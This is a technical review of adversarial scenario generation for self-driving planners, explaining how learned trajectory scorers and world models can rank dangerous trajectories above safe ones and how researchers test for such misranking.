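# Adversarial Scenario Generation for Finding Where Learned Driving Cost Functions Prefer Dangerous Trajectories

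## How a learned cost function picks a trajectory, and what misranking is

Adversarial scenario generation is a family of simulation methods for testing self-driving vehicles. Engineers search for or generate dangerous situations, rather than waiting for them to occur on the road, and check whether the software driving the vehicle under test (the ego vehicle) handles them safely.

A common target of adversarial scenario generation is the propose-and-score planner. A planner is the part of the driving software that decides where the vehicle will go over the next few seconds. This type generates a set of candidate trajectories, which are possible future paths with speeds attached. A learned function, the scorer, gives each candidate a number, and the vehicle follows the candidate with the best number. If lower numbers are better, engineers call the scorer a cost function.

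The scorer learns mostly from uneventful driving. In situations that are rare in its training data, it may misrank candidate trajectories, rating a dangerous one above a safer one that was available in the same scene. Simulators usually count collisions rather than misrankings, and many collisions have nothing to do with the ranking.

### One planning step

*Driving on Registers* (Kirby, Boulch and colleagues, 2026) presents DrivoR, a planner that follows the sequence with few complications. An image network compresses pictures from four cameras into 64 short lists of numbers, sixteen per camera, which serve as the scene representation. A second network turns this representation, plus the ego vehicle's speed, acceleration and navigation command, into 64 candidate trajectories. A third network takes each finished candidate together with the scene representation and outputs six sub-scores for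 criteria such as collision and comfort. A fixed formula combines the six into one score, and the planner picks the candidate with the highest score.

Ang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CLOVER*, use the same architecture and write the step compactly. For an observation o, a generator produces candidates τ₁ to τ₆₄, the scorer S predicts sub-scores for each, and a rule Γ merges them. The planner's output is

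τ* = argmaxᵢ Γ(S(o, τᵢ)),

that is, the candidate whose merged number is largest. Each candidate consists of eight positions and headings half a second apart, so it covers four seconds of driving. On one data-centre graphics processor the whole step takes about a tenth of a second.

Other planners start from a list of road users. *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues, 2022) introduced one called DriveIRL, which was tested on the Las Vegas Strip. It receives the type, bounding box and speed of every nearby car, cyclist and pedestrian, along with a map, a route and about a second of history. Hand-written code generates 50 to 150 candidate trajectories along the route, ranging from hard braking at 5 m/s² to accelerating at 1.5 m/s². A rule-based filter removes candidates that would collide under fixed assumptions about the other road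 users, and the scorer chooses among the rest.

Some planners have no generator. For example, the one that Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained in *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer* picks from 16,384 stored trajectories. In every variant, the scorer is a separable part. *Designing Versatile Samples for Learned Trajectory Scoring* (2026) points out that engineers can retrain it while the rest of the planner stays frozen.

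### Two ways to train a scorer

DriveIRL's scorer learns to prefer what a human did. For each recorded scene, training treats the expert's trajectory τ* as the right answer and raises its reward r relative to the rewards of the other candidates. The probability of choosing it is

P(τ*) = exp r(τ*) / Σ exp r(τ),

where the sum runs over the candidates, and training on more than 500 hours of Las Vegas driving makes this probability as large as possible. The resulting score measures resemblance to an expert. Collision risk enters only indirectly, through inputs such as the estimated time to collision.

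DrivoR's scorer learns to predict the results of six rule-based checks. During training, a program with access to the recorded future checks whether each candidate trajectory hits something, leaves the road, brakes too harshly and so on. The scorer has to predict these results from only the camera images and the candidate. Kirby and colleagues found that predicting the six results separately worked better than predicting a single combined score (90.0 against 88.2 out of 100 on their validation scenes). Separate predictions also let engineers change the weight of each check after training, for example to make the car more cautious.

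Early scorers classified candidates by their distance from the human's path. The Hydra-MDP planners later added several rule-based metrics, and Li, Chang and colleagues then dropped human demonstrations as a training target altogether. A rule-trained scorer has the advantage of getting labels for candidates that crash, but both types still learn from scenes that somebody drove through, mostly without incident.

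### Open loop, closed loop and the PDM score

An open-loop test gives the planner one recorded moment and scores the trajectory it outputs against the recording. A closed-loop test simulates the drive. The planner outputs a trajectory, the vehicle moves a little, and the planner plans again from the new situation, so small errors can build up as they do on the road.

In a closed-loop test, the other road users may or may not react to the ego vehicle. Phan-Minh and colleagues test DriveIRL in closed loop, but the other vehicles replay their recorded movements. If the ego vehicle drives more slowly than the human did, a car behind may run into it. Phan-Minh and colleagues therefore treat their safety figure as a lower bound.

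Many scorer studies use *NAVSIM* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of recorded driving scenes. The planner receives real sensor data once and commits to a four-second trajectory. A simulated controller then steers the ego vehicle along it while the other agents follow the recording. This is an open-loop test with a short simulation inside it. *S2Planner* (2026) states that the result describes one trajectory against a fixed future and does not directly measure performance on a longer drive among agents that respond.

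NAVSIM then gives the trajectory a PDM score between 0 and 1 (the name comes from the Predictive Driver Model, a rule-based planner):

PDM score = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12.

NC and DAC are safety gates. NC is 0 if the ego vehicle causes a collision with a road user, 0.5 if it hits a static object and 1 otherwise. DAC is 0 if the vehicle leaves the drivable area and 1 otherwise. The bracket is a weighted average. EP is progress along the route, as a share of the progress a rule-based planner could safely make. TTC is 0 if at any moment the vehicle would hit a road user within a set time by holding its speed and heading, and 1 otherwise. C is 1 if acceleration and jerk stay within comfortable limits.

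Suppose the car ahead brakes hard, and the set contains one candidate that brakes and one that keeps its speed and hits the car. The numbers below are invented. The "predicted" columns show what a DrivoR-type scorer might output.

| | Brakes, true | Brakes, predicted | Keeps speed, true | Keeps speed, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NC (gate) | 1 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.95 |
| DAC (gate) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
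| EP (weight 5) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| TTC (weight 5) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| C (weight 2) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| PDM score | 0.917 | 0.908 | 0 | 0.910 |

The braking candidate's true score is (4 + 5 + 2)/12, or 0.917. The colliding candidate gets full marks for progress and comfort, which would be worth 7/12, but the collision gate reduces its true score to zero. The scorer, however, ranks candidates by predicted scores. It predicts 0.95 for the colliding candidate's collision gate, and the extra progress more than makes up the difference. The colliding candidate's predicted score is about 0.003 higher, so the planner chooses it and drives into the car ahead.

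The PDM score combines safety with progress, so a lower score does not necessarily mean more danger. A candidate that stands still can earn 7/12 (no progress, everything else perfect), and so can one that makes full progress and narrowly misses another vehicle. Anyone looking for misrankings therefore has to check the sub-scores. The score also ignores some collisions, such as another car hitting the ego vehicle from behind. The formula applies to one trajectory at a time, and *S2Planner* warns against applying it to a benchmark's averaged columns. Applying it to the averages that Dauner and colleagues report for a baseline that holds its speed and heading would give 17.9 out of 100, whereas the baseline's actual mean score is 20.6.

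Open-loop scores predict fairly well how planners will rank in closed-loop driving. Dauner and colleagues compared 151 planners and found that, for every type of planner, the PDM score tracked closed-loop results better than distance from the human's path did. They also caution that a high PDM score does not guarantee good closed-loop driving. DrivoR scores 93.7 out of 100 on NAVSIM. On HUGSIM, a closed-loop benchmark with reconstructed camera images, it scores 35.7 overall and 18.8 on the hard scenarios, which include aggressive vehicles. HUGSIM uses a different formula, so the gap does not measure a drop in performance, but the NAVSIM score should not be read as a forecast of the HUGSIM score. NAVSIM v2 moves partway towards closed-loop testing by scoring a second round of prepared scenes, giving most weight to those that start near where the planner's first trajectory ended. It also adds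 gates for driving direction and traffic lights.

### Four causes of a crash, and how to tell them apart

Some simulated crashes are unavoidable. If a pedestrian steps out three metres in front of a car travelling at 50 km/h, no trajectory will prevent a collision. A scenario is avoidable if at least one feasible ego trajectory stays safe. We can learn nothing about the scorer from a crash in an unavoidable scenario.

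A safe trajectory may also exist but not be among the candidates. *TreeIRL* (Tomov, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that DriveIRL's hand-written generator sometimes proposes nothing suitable, and replaces it with a search procedure for that reason. The range of good endpoints can be very narrow. In one stopping scene in *DriveTTO* (Rao, Tang and colleagues, 2026), it was 0.30 m wide, and shifting the requested endpoint sideways by 5 cm lowered the PDM score from 100 to 0 on a 100-point scale.

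The planner may also have had the scene wrong. If its perception network misses a vehicle, the scorer rates every candidate as though that vehicle were not there. Wrong predictions cause similar errors. DriveIRL assumes that pedestrians keep their current velocity, so its time-to-collision input is wrong whenever one of them turns. When Phan-Minh and colleagues removed that input, their collision measure in closed-loop replay rose from 0.001 to 0.055, though the experiment did not measure ranking errors.

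The remaining cause is misranking, where the planner had adequate information and a safe candidate, but the scorer ranked a dangerous one highest, as in the invented example above. Rao and colleagues report that in difficult scenes, such scoring errors can lead a planner to select a trajectory that scores zero even though the set contained better ones.

Engineers can separate the causes by simulating every candidate, including the ones the planner rejected, and comparing the true ranking with the scorer's. If the set contained a safe candidate and the scorer ranked an unsafe one above it, the failure is a misranking. If every candidate fails, engineers can search outside the set with full knowledge of what the other road users will do. Finding a safe trajectory there means the generator failed to propose one. Finding none suggests that the failure was unavoidable, but this is weaker evidence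 because the search may have missed a safe trajectory.

A planner may choose the wrong trajectory because of an error in perception or prediction rather than in ranking. With a planner like DriveIRL, a tester can in principle check this easily by correcting the list of road users, substituting their true future movements and running the scorer again. If the dangerous candidate still ranks first, the ranking is at fault. A planner that works directly from camera images has no such list to correct, so misperceiving a scene is hard to distinguish from misranking its candidates.

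Ang and colleagues simulated all 64 candidate trajectories in each of 12,146 NAVSIM test scenes. The trajectories that a DrivoR baseline selected had a mean true score of 0.9369. An oracle that always picks the best candidate would have scored 0.9933. They call this difference, here 0.0564, ranking regret. A perfect score is 1, so about nine tenths of the planner's shortfall came from failing to pick the best candidate. Regret also includes lost progress and comfort, so it does not follow that nine tenths of the planner's crashes were misrankings.

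Ang and colleagues also measured misranking more directly. They paired candidates whose true score was at least 0.95 with candidates at 0.50 or below, which include trajectories that collide or leave the road. Their own planner's scorer ranked the better candidate higher in 94.72% of pairs. That is good, but a planner faces many such pairs in every scene, and it will choose a bad trajectory if it ranks just one low-scoring candidate above all the others.

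Adding candidates alone does not solve the problem. When Rao and colleagues enlarged the candidate pools of six planners, the best available score rose, but the score of the trajectory that a single scorer selected fell. In their main NAVSIM test, 1.63% of scenes (about 200) ended with a PDM score of zero, which means a collision or a departure from the drivable area. Their search method found a trajectory with a non-zero score in 51.35% of those cases on average. At least roughly half of the failures were therefore avoidable against the recorded traffic, whether they came from the candidates or the selection.

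All these figures rely on a fixed recorded future, so the check takes little compute. In closed loop, traffic reacts differently to each candidate, so each one needs its own simulation run, and the result depends on how realistic the simulated drivers are.

### Adversarial scenarios

An adversarial scenario is a traffic situation searched for or generated to make the planner fail, usually by changing the behaviour of another road user, the adversary. For example, a tester might make a recorded lane change happen half a second earlier or end in sudden braking. Ordinary test driving seldom produces such cases because most driving is uneventful. In the DriveIRL data, 89.6% of the scenarios carry the tag "straight". On the recordings behind NAVSIM, holding speed and heading constant earns a PDM score of 79%, against 91% for the human drivers. Dauner and colleagues therefore removed the easy scenes,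 which cut that baseline's score to 22%. They also removed scenes in which the human's own trajectory scored below 0.8, so every remaining scene has an acceptable solution that a human driver has already found. Once a tester moves another car, the human's recorded trajectory no longer proves that such a solution exists, and the tester has to establish that again.

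## Why a cost learned from safe driving can rank danger wrongly

A scorer has to weigh progress against danger. The two seldom conflict in uneventful driving, so the recordings contain little evidence about how heavily to weigh one against the other.

### The loss and its gradient

DriveIRL's training method, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, infers what drivers value from how they drove. Written with a cost C = −r instead of a reward, its probability of choosing candidate τᵢ is

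P(τᵢ) = exp(−C(τᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(−C(τⱼ)).

In the simplest version, the cost is a weighted sum of measured features, C(τ) = Σₖ wₖ fₖ(τ). Making the demonstration τ* as probable as possible means minimising

L = −log P(τ*) = C(τ*) + log Σⱼ exp(−C(τⱼ)).

Differentiating with respect to one weight gives

∂L/∂wₖ = fₖ(τ*) − Σⱼ P(τⱼ) fₖ(τⱼ).

The gradient for a feature's weight is the demonstration's value of the feature minus the feature's average over the candidates, each counted in proportion to its current probability. Training moves the weight in the opposite direction. If the human stayed further from other cars than the average candidate does, the gradient on closeness is negative and its weight rises. *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Wu and Lv, 2020) derives this expression for motorway driving, and *Efficient Sampling-Based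 Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2020) derives it for roundabouts.

The expression depends only on differences between candidates. If a feature has the same value for every candidate, its average equals the demonstration's value, so its gradient is exactly zero.

### A cut-in, worked through

Take a cost with two features:

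cost = w₁ × metres of progress lost + w₂ × closeness to others,

where closeness runs from 0 (nobody near) to 1 (contact). Suppose closeness is zero for every candidate in every training scene. Training then adjusts w₁ and leaves w₂ wherever it started. Huang and colleagues start their weights at small random values around zero, so w₂ = 0.05 is a realistic leftover. They also penalise large weights, a common precaution called regularisation, and with no gradient to oppose it the penalty pulls w₂ further towards zero.

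Let w₁ = 0.1. Another car now cuts in, and the planner can brake, losing 8 metres, or drive on into contact.

| | Progress lost | Closeness | Cost if w₂ = 0.05 | Cost if w₂ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes | 8 m | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Drives on | 0 m | 1 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

The car drives on with w₂ = 0.05 and brakes only if w₂ exceeds 0.8, sixteen times the value that training left in place. The engineers would not have seen this problem in the training loss, because the scorer fits every recorded scene equally well with either value.

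Total absence is an extreme case, so suppose that a share p of the training scenes are cut-ins like this one and that the human always brakes. Hold w₁ at 0.1, average the loss over scenes and add a penalty of 0.01 × w₂². (Huang and colleagues use the same coefficient but sum over scenes, which makes their penalty relatively weaker.) Training settles where the two pulls balance:

p × P(drives on) = 0.02 × w₂.

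At w₂ = 0.8 both candidates have the same cost, so P(drives on) is one half and p is 0.032. The car therefore brakes only if cut-ins make up more than 3.2% of the training scenes. At 1%, w₂ settles near 0.31 and the car still drives on. Without the penalty, w₂ would eventually exceed 0.8 however rare the cut-ins were, but each pass through the data would move it only slightly.

Engineers can counteract the rarity of dangerous situations by reweighting scenes during training. Phan-Minh and colleagues use focal loss, which multiplies each scene's loss by (1 − P(τ*))², where P(τ*) is the probability the scorer assigns to the human's trajectory. A scene where this probability is already 0.9 counts for a hundredth of its normal weight, so scenes the scorer gets wrong have more influence. Focal loss doesn't help if the dangerous situation never occurs in the data.

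Most current scorers are neural networks rather than weighted sums. Their gradient has the same form, with the sensitivity of the cost to each network parameter in place of the feature value. But a network shares its parameters across situations, so training on ordinary scenes also changes its output for a cut-in it has never seen, and the resulting ranking may be right or wrong. The linear example therefore shows that the loss does not guarantee a correct ranking, but it does not show how often a given network will misrank.

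### Colliding candidates in the training set

A good reply to this argument is that some candidates are unsafe even though the human drove safely. A generator that proposes everything from hard braking to acceleration will propose some trajectories that run into the car ahead, so closeness varies within the scene. Tomov and colleagues train on 1,360 hours of driving. They rule out candidates that collide with another road user's recorded future path, then use the remaining candidate nearest to the human's path as the correct answer. The colliding candidates stay in the sum as wrong answers, so training raises their cost.

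This removes the zero gradient if the generator proposes collisions during training, but some generators do not. The sampler that Wu and colleagues use keeps only collision-free paths, on the reasoning that the demonstrators also avoided collisions. A feature that recorded collisions would therefore be zero for every candidate. Their cost function instead uses distances to the other vehicle, which vary among safe candidates, so it learns something about proximity, but its training never compares a near miss with a crash.

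Training on colliding candidates also doesn't determine what the scorer learns to penalise. In a recorded scene with steady traffic, a candidate usually has to do something odd to collide, such as accelerating towards the car ahead. A network can therefore fit the training scenes by penalising either collisions or unusual changes in speed. When another car cuts in, holding speed is dangerous and the safe candidate brakes unusually hard, so penalising unusual changes in speed favours the dangerous candidate.

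The size of the penalty is also uncertain. Huang and colleagues generated candidate trajectories that could collide, so they could have learned the collision weight from data. Instead, they set it by hand to −10 in their reward function because this reproduced drivers' behaviour more accurately than a learned weight did. They measured how closely trajectories resembled human ones, but did not test whether the reward function ranked trajectories correctly by danger.

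A gradient can also point the wrong way. *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (2021) describes a test of an existing driver model on 3,279 lane changes recorded on German motorways, none of which involved a crash. The researchers learned a separate reward function from each lane change, then put the resulting simulated driver back into the same scene with perfect knowledge of where the other vehicles would go. Of these simulated drivers, 26.7% collided and another 15.0% left the road.

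The researchers traced many of the collisions to the closeness feature, a fixed, bump-shaped penalty around each vehicle. Human drivers changing lanes often passed through the edge of the bump around a car in the next lane. Their demonstrations therefore scored higher on closeness than the alternatives, and the gradient pushed the feature's weight down. With the weight so low, the simulated driver stayed in its lane and hit the slower vehicle ahead. The researchers think more data would not have helped much because the feature itself was at fault, and they suggest replacing it with time to collision. The study measured simulated collisions rather than misrankings, and its simulated drivers planned only a fifth of a second ahead, which probably caused some of the crashes. Still, it shows that training on safe demonstrations can set the penalty for danger too low even when the gradient is not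 zero.

Rule-trained scorers such as DrivoR's avoid part of this problem, because their collision labels do not depend on what the human did and a fixed formula sets the trade-off between safety and progress. They still learn only from the scenes and candidate trajectories in their training data. According to *Designing Versatile Samples for Learned Trajectory Scoring*, a planner's proposals cluster in a narrow region of the possible trajectories, which makes it hard for the scorer to identify the best one. Extra training samples can widen that region, but adding candidates to a recorded scene does not change what the other cars did in it.

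### Inferring constraints from safe driving

Other work tries to learn hard limits that no amount of progress can outweigh. In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) reason that if an expert minimises a known cost, any physically possible route with a lower cost than the expert's must have broken some rule. Their method samples these lower-cost trajectories, labels them unsafe, and searches for a set of forbidden states consistent with both the safe and the unsafe examples.

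In the cut-in example, one demonstration would be enough to infer that driving on was forbidden, because the human gave up 8 metres of progress when driving on would have had a lower cost. In a toy problem on a 5 × 5 grid, Chou and colleagues found that four safe demonstrations alone left 256 possible forbidden sets. Adding the inferred unsafe trajectories cut the number to three.

The inference requires a cost that is known in advance, but the cost is what a scorer is supposed to learn. Chou and colleagues assume a known cost because a driver who takes a detour may have been avoiding something forbidden or may have preferred the other route. They also prove that if the system moves at most Δx in one time step, safe demonstrations can establish with certainty only the outermost layer of the forbidden region, at most Δx deep. A driver who never met a cut-in never chose a higher-cost trajectory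 to avoid one, so the demonstrations contain no such choice to infer from.

Rezaee and Yadmellat (2021), in *How To Not Drive*, apply a related idea to recorded traffic on a Californian motorway. A simple planner picks the lowest-cost of 91 candidate trajectories. Whenever its choice looks unlike human driving, training marks that choice as forbidden and repeats the process. The finished planner collided in 0.5% of cases, left the road in 0.3% and found no permitted trajectory in 1.6%. These figures come from single plans tested against replayed traffic and don't measure ranking errors. Rezaee and Yadmellat describe the constraints as rather restrictive. Judging plans by their likeness to human driving has a more basic weakness for rare events, because emergency braking is also unlike most human driving and the method could forbid it.

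Later work relaxes some of the assumptions. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) uses only safe demonstrations to learn a model of how the system moves. It then uses the model to generate nearby trajectories that would have earned more reward, and treats these as synthetic unsafe examples. The method still assumes that the experts are at least locally optimal and, in its main form, that the reward is known. Its experiments cover simulated robot control rather than traffic. *DRIVE* (2025) learns soft constraints from expert driving and plans with them, but enough progress can still outweigh the penalty for violating them.

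Even a successful method may not learn what its users expect. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, show that constraint learning recovers the states from which failure is inevitable, rather than the failures themselves. An expert driver avoids being five metres behind a stationary lorry at motorway speed as carefully as hitting it. The set of these states is useful for a planner, but it depends on the vehicle that collected the data. A constraint learned from a car with good brakes would be too lenient for a heavy van.

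All these methods learn fastest from situations in which the limit changed what the expert did. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) builds on this by using the current uncertainty about a constraint to choose which demonstrations to collect next. Adversarial scenario generation similarly concentrates testing on situations about which the existing data provide little information.

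### Why the top-ranked candidate tends to be overrated

A scorer that is accurate on average can still mislead the planner, because the planner picks the candidate with the best score. A trajectory can score high because it is good or because the scorer has overestimated it, so picking the highest score favors overestimated trajectories as well as good ones.

Suppose 64 candidates are equally good and the scorer adds an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ to each. The highest score will then be too high by about 2.3σ on average. With the 16,384 stored trajectories that Li and colleagues use, the figure would be about 4σ. The overestimate is smaller in practice because the scorer tends to make similar errors on similar trajectories.

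The problem is worse in dangerous scenes because fewer candidates are safe. In ordinary traffic most candidates are safe, so an overrated winner is probably a safe one. In a tight cut-in, perhaps 2 of the 64 are safe. The most favorable error among the 62 dangerous candidates is then about 1.8σ larger, on average, than the more favorable error of the two safe ones, so a safe candidate needs a true advantage of roughly that size to draw level.

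Measurements on NAVSIM are consistent with this. Among candidates that Ang and colleagues' scorer rated at 0.95 or higher, 69.74% had a perfect true score, so high ratings were informative but far from a guarantee. Raising the number of candidates from 32 to 64 improved the selected PDM score from 93.9 to 94.5, but raising it to 96 lowered the score slightly, to 94.4. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) reports a training change that lifted the oracle score from 96.94 to 99.77 out of 100, but the selected score rose only from 93.24 to 94.75, so the regret grew from 3.70 to 5.03. These figures all measure selection against recorded traffic, and they include progress and comfort as well as safety.

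The harder a planner searches for a high score, the more it relies on the scorer being accurate. Xu, Zablocki and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Trajectory Optimization for Autonomous Driving*, freeze a scorer and search for trajectories that maximise it. Their procedure samples 64 trajectories around the planner's choice, keeps the eight with the highest scores, samples again around those, and repeats. When the scorers had been trained on a fixed list of trajectories, the search made the final driving score worse than the planner's alone, even though the same scorers did well in ordinary ranking tests. Their scores were accurate for the trajectories on the list but unreliable for those that fell between them.

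The same search improved all seven planners when it used DrivoR's scorer, which had learned from freely generated trajectories. It raised DrivoR's own score on NAVSIM v2 from 54.6 to 56.3. Scorers therefore differ in how much they overrate trajectories, and one that stays accurate over a wider range can withstand more optimisation. Xu and colleagues still penalise trajectories that stray far from the planner's own proposals, because the search may find some there that the scorer "rates highly but cannot truly judge".

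An adversarial search also selects for the scorer's errors. It holds the scorer fixed and varies the traffic to find scenes where those errors favour a dangerous candidate. Because the search looks for the worst cases, the failures it finds show that such scenes exist, but not how common they are. A planner that scores futures predicted by a learned world model can also favour a dangerous candidate if the model wrongly predicts a safe ending.

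### The search for misranking, stated formally

Let s be a scene, T(s) the candidates the planner has available in it, and C(τ, s) the scorer's cost. Let p(s) be the plausibility of the scene under a traffic prior, and let H(τ, s) be the true probability that following τ ends in a collision. A search for misranking looks for a scene s and two trajectories a and b in T(s) such that

- p(s) ≥ ε, so the scene is plausible enough to matter;
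- H(a, s) is high and H(b, s) is low, so a is dangerous and b is safe;
- C(a, s) < C(b, s), so the scorer prefers a.

The search can maximise the margin C(b, s) − C(a, s), which is 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75 in the cut-in example. If a also has the lowest cost in T(s), the planner will choose it.

Adversarial testing usually has the simpler objective of finding a plausible s in which the ego vehicle collides. It treats the planner as a black box and needs only one simulation per scene, whereas a misranking search needs access to the candidates and their costs, plus a simulation of each candidate it compares. However, because b must be a safe trajectory that the planner already had, the misranking search excludes unavoidable crashes and those in which the generator proposed nothing safe. The margin also guides the search before it finds a failure, since a scene in which the scorer rates braking only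 slightly better is a good starting point for finding a misranking.

A collision search can also miss a misranking. The scorer may rank a dangerous candidate above a safe one but rank another safe candidate above both. The ego vehicle then follows the top-ranked candidate without colliding, so the run passes a test that only counts collisions.

H, which defines the true order, counts only collisions because a lower PDM score doesn't necessarily mean more danger. H also can't rely on hindsight. Two scenes can look identical to the planner until the neighbouring car either cuts in or stays in its lane, so no scorer can prefer braking in one and driving on in the other. H therefore has to be the probability of a collision across the futures that were plausible given what the planner could observe. If only one neighbour in a million would cut in at that moment, driving on may have been the right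 choice even in the recording where it ended in a crash.

In closed loop, the outcome of a candidate also depends on what the planner does next, since replanning may correct a poor choice in time. A tester has to decide whether H refers to following the candidate to its end or to following only its first step and then replanning. The first option tests the scorer's rating of that trajectory alone, while the second is closer to the risk on the road.

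## Direct tests of how scorers rank safe and dangerous trajectories

A direct test of ranking gives a scorer at least two options whose true order the tester knows and checks which one it rates higher. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 come closer to this than a collision count does. Some compare candidate trajectories, while others compare predicted futures or recorded clips.

### Predicted futures that leave out the crash

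Some planners judge a candidate trajectory by first predicting what would happen if the vehicle followed it. A driving world model makes this prediction by generating the next few seconds of video from the current camera image and the candidate trajectory. A fixed rule can then score the video. The world model and the rule together act as the scorer, which can misrank a dangerous trajectory if the model wrongly generates a safe outcome for it.

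*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tested how often this happens. The researchers took 100 dashcam clips of real accidents involving the recording car. They gave each world model a single frame from shortly before the impact and the car's actual path, but no information about how anyone else would move. They labelled each generated video as showing a collision or not, without knowing which model had produced it.

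With half a second left before impact, two existing models, Vista and GEM, generated a collision in 9% of the clips and 12% of the clips respectively. A new model trained on accident videos as well as routine driving did so in 86%. Uncertainty about the distant future can't explain the difference, because the impact was only half a second away.

The existing models avoided the crash in several ways. Sometimes the other vehicle changed course or faded out of the picture. More often, the generated car left the path it was supposed to follow, for example by braking, or the gap to the other vehicle stopped closing. These last two errors accounted for nearly two thirds of each model's scenes. Unrequested braking is especially harmful in a scorer, because a candidate that drives on is then scored as if it stopped.

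The study attributes these errors to survivorship bias. Recordings contain dangerous moments, but the drivers and safety operators in them resolve most conflicts in time. A model trained on the recordings therefore learns what follows a dangerous moment mostly from cases that ended well. This is the same problem as in the previous section's cut-in example, but in video.

The lack of accidents in the existing models' training data may not explain the whole gap, however. The new model had trained on other clips from the same dashcam collection, so familiarity with this type of footage may also have helped. The study does not include a model trained on the same collection with the crashes removed, which would have made the comparison fairer. The researchers did check whether the new model had merely learned to predict collisions in any dashcam footage. On 50 uneventful clips from the collection,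 it generated a collision in 8%, compared with 2% for each of the existing models. On 100 clips from nuScenes, a dataset of ordinary urban driving, no model exceeded 1%. The new model was clearly responding to what was in the scene, but a false alarm rate of 8% would still cause a lot of needless braking.

### Choosing between two trajectories

The same study then used the world models to choose between trajectories. Two planners, ExploreVLA and AutoVLA, each proposed one candidate for each NAVSIM scene. The researchers kept 200 scenes in which one candidate had a PDM score above 0.9 and the other a score below 0.2, with each planner supplying the better candidate in 100 of them. Even standing still can earn 7/12, so a score below 0.2 nearly always means that the trajectory collides or leaves the drivable area. Choosing the lower-scoring candidate is thus usually a misranking.

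Vista and the new model each generated a video for both candidates, and the same hand-written formula scored all the videos:

R = S × (5·TTC + 5·P + 2·C) / 12.

S is a safety gate that falls below 1 if another road user appears to come within half a metre, and it falls further the earlier this happens. TTC measures how long the vehicle keeps a safe clearance, P rewards appropriate progress and C rewards comfort. Both models used the same formula, so any difference in their choices came from the predicted futures.

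The candidates chosen with Vista had a mean PDM score of 0.637, compared with 0.783 for those chosen with the new model and 0.959 for an oracle. If the worse candidates averaged between 0 and 0.2, these means imply that choosing with Vista gave the better candidate in roughly 58% to 66% of scenes, and choosing with the new model did so in roughly 77% to 82%. Random choice would do so in 50%, so Vista was only modestly better than chance.

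Some of the remaining errors may occur because the formula checks for nearby road users in the generated footage but does not check whether the vehicle has left the drivable area. A candidate that drives onto the pavement without approaching anyone would still get a perfect safety-gate score, even if the video were accurate. The scenes were also selected for extreme disagreement between two planners, so the result does not measure how often a planner would face such a choice.

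The researchers repeated the comparison with real camera images of a pedestrian dummy. On two days in February and March 2026, a safety operator drove a research van along a controlled route in Wisconsin while someone pulled the dummy across its path on a wheeled cart. In some trials the dummy emerged from behind a parked vehicle, and some trials had snow. From each of six trials, the researchers picked five moments before the crossing and five while the operator was braking for the dummy. The options at each moment were to continue or brake, and the operator's actual choice counted as correct.

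| | Before the crossing (30 moments) | During the crossing (30 moments) |
|---|---|---|
| Vista | 100% correct | 30% correct |
| New model | 90% correct | 100% correct |

Vista thus scored driving on above braking at 21 of the 30 moments during the crossing. In one example, its rewards were 0.75 for continuing and 0.59 for braking, while the new model's were 0.06 and 0.98. In all three of its errors, the new model scored braking higher too early, at the last moment tested before the dummy began to cross.

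These trials are a small test, since moments from the same trial are so alike that the evidence is nearer to six independent cases than to sixty. The van travelled at only about 2 to 4 m/s, and neither model controlled it. The new model takes about 23 seconds to generate one short video, far too long for a planner that has to decide several times a second. Still, the trials show that the preference for driving on also occurs outside benchmark data, and that the new model kept its advantage with a camera and a location it had not trained on.

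In both experiments, the error was in the predicted future rather than in a learned cost. Retraining a cost function would not help if the world model kept predicting safe outcomes for dangerous trajectories.

### Ranking risk with and without accidents in the data

Lu, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested a learned risk estimate in *RISE*, a planner that predicts the future one step at a time, in a compressed form instead of as video. After each step, a small network called the Latent Evaluator estimates how risky the predicted future looks, and the planner decides whether predicting further is worth the computation.

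Recorded driving gives the evaluator few examples of danger, so Lu and colleagues generated some. They took single frames from NAVSIM and nuScenes, wrote descriptions of incidents that could follow, and used the video generator Wan 2.7 to produce a ten-second clip of each incident. Human annotators removed badly distorted clips and marked the frame in which each incident began. The resulting dataset, CounterDrive, has 7,445 training clips and 1,511 test clips.

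When a generated clip contains a verified incident, training compares it with the recording it was generated from. The evaluator must give the two about the same risk before the incident, and give the generated clip a higher risk from the start of the incident onwards.

Lu and colleagues measured the result with AUC, short for "area under the curve". Pick one hazardous case and one safe case at random. AUC is the probability that the evaluator gives the hazardous one the higher risk, with ties counting as half:

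AUC = P(r_hazard > r_safe) + ½ P(r_hazard = r_safe).

For example, suppose three hazardous clips receive risks of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three safe clips receive 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Pairing each hazardous clip with each safe one gives nine pairs. The hazardous clip has the higher risk in all except 0.4 against 0.5, so the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. Only the order counts, so doubling every risk would leave the AUC unchanged.

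| Evaluator trained | 1 s ahead | 2 s | 3 s | 4 s | Accuracy at recognising accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without CounterDrive | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| With CounterDrive | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.96 |

Without the generated accidents, the evaluator could not distinguish hazardous futures from safe ones at all, partly because it had learned a different task. Its training targets came from a formula that scored the planner's own trajectories in recorded scenes on collisions, near misses, comfort and distance from the human's path. Those targets did not require it to recognise an accident in progress.

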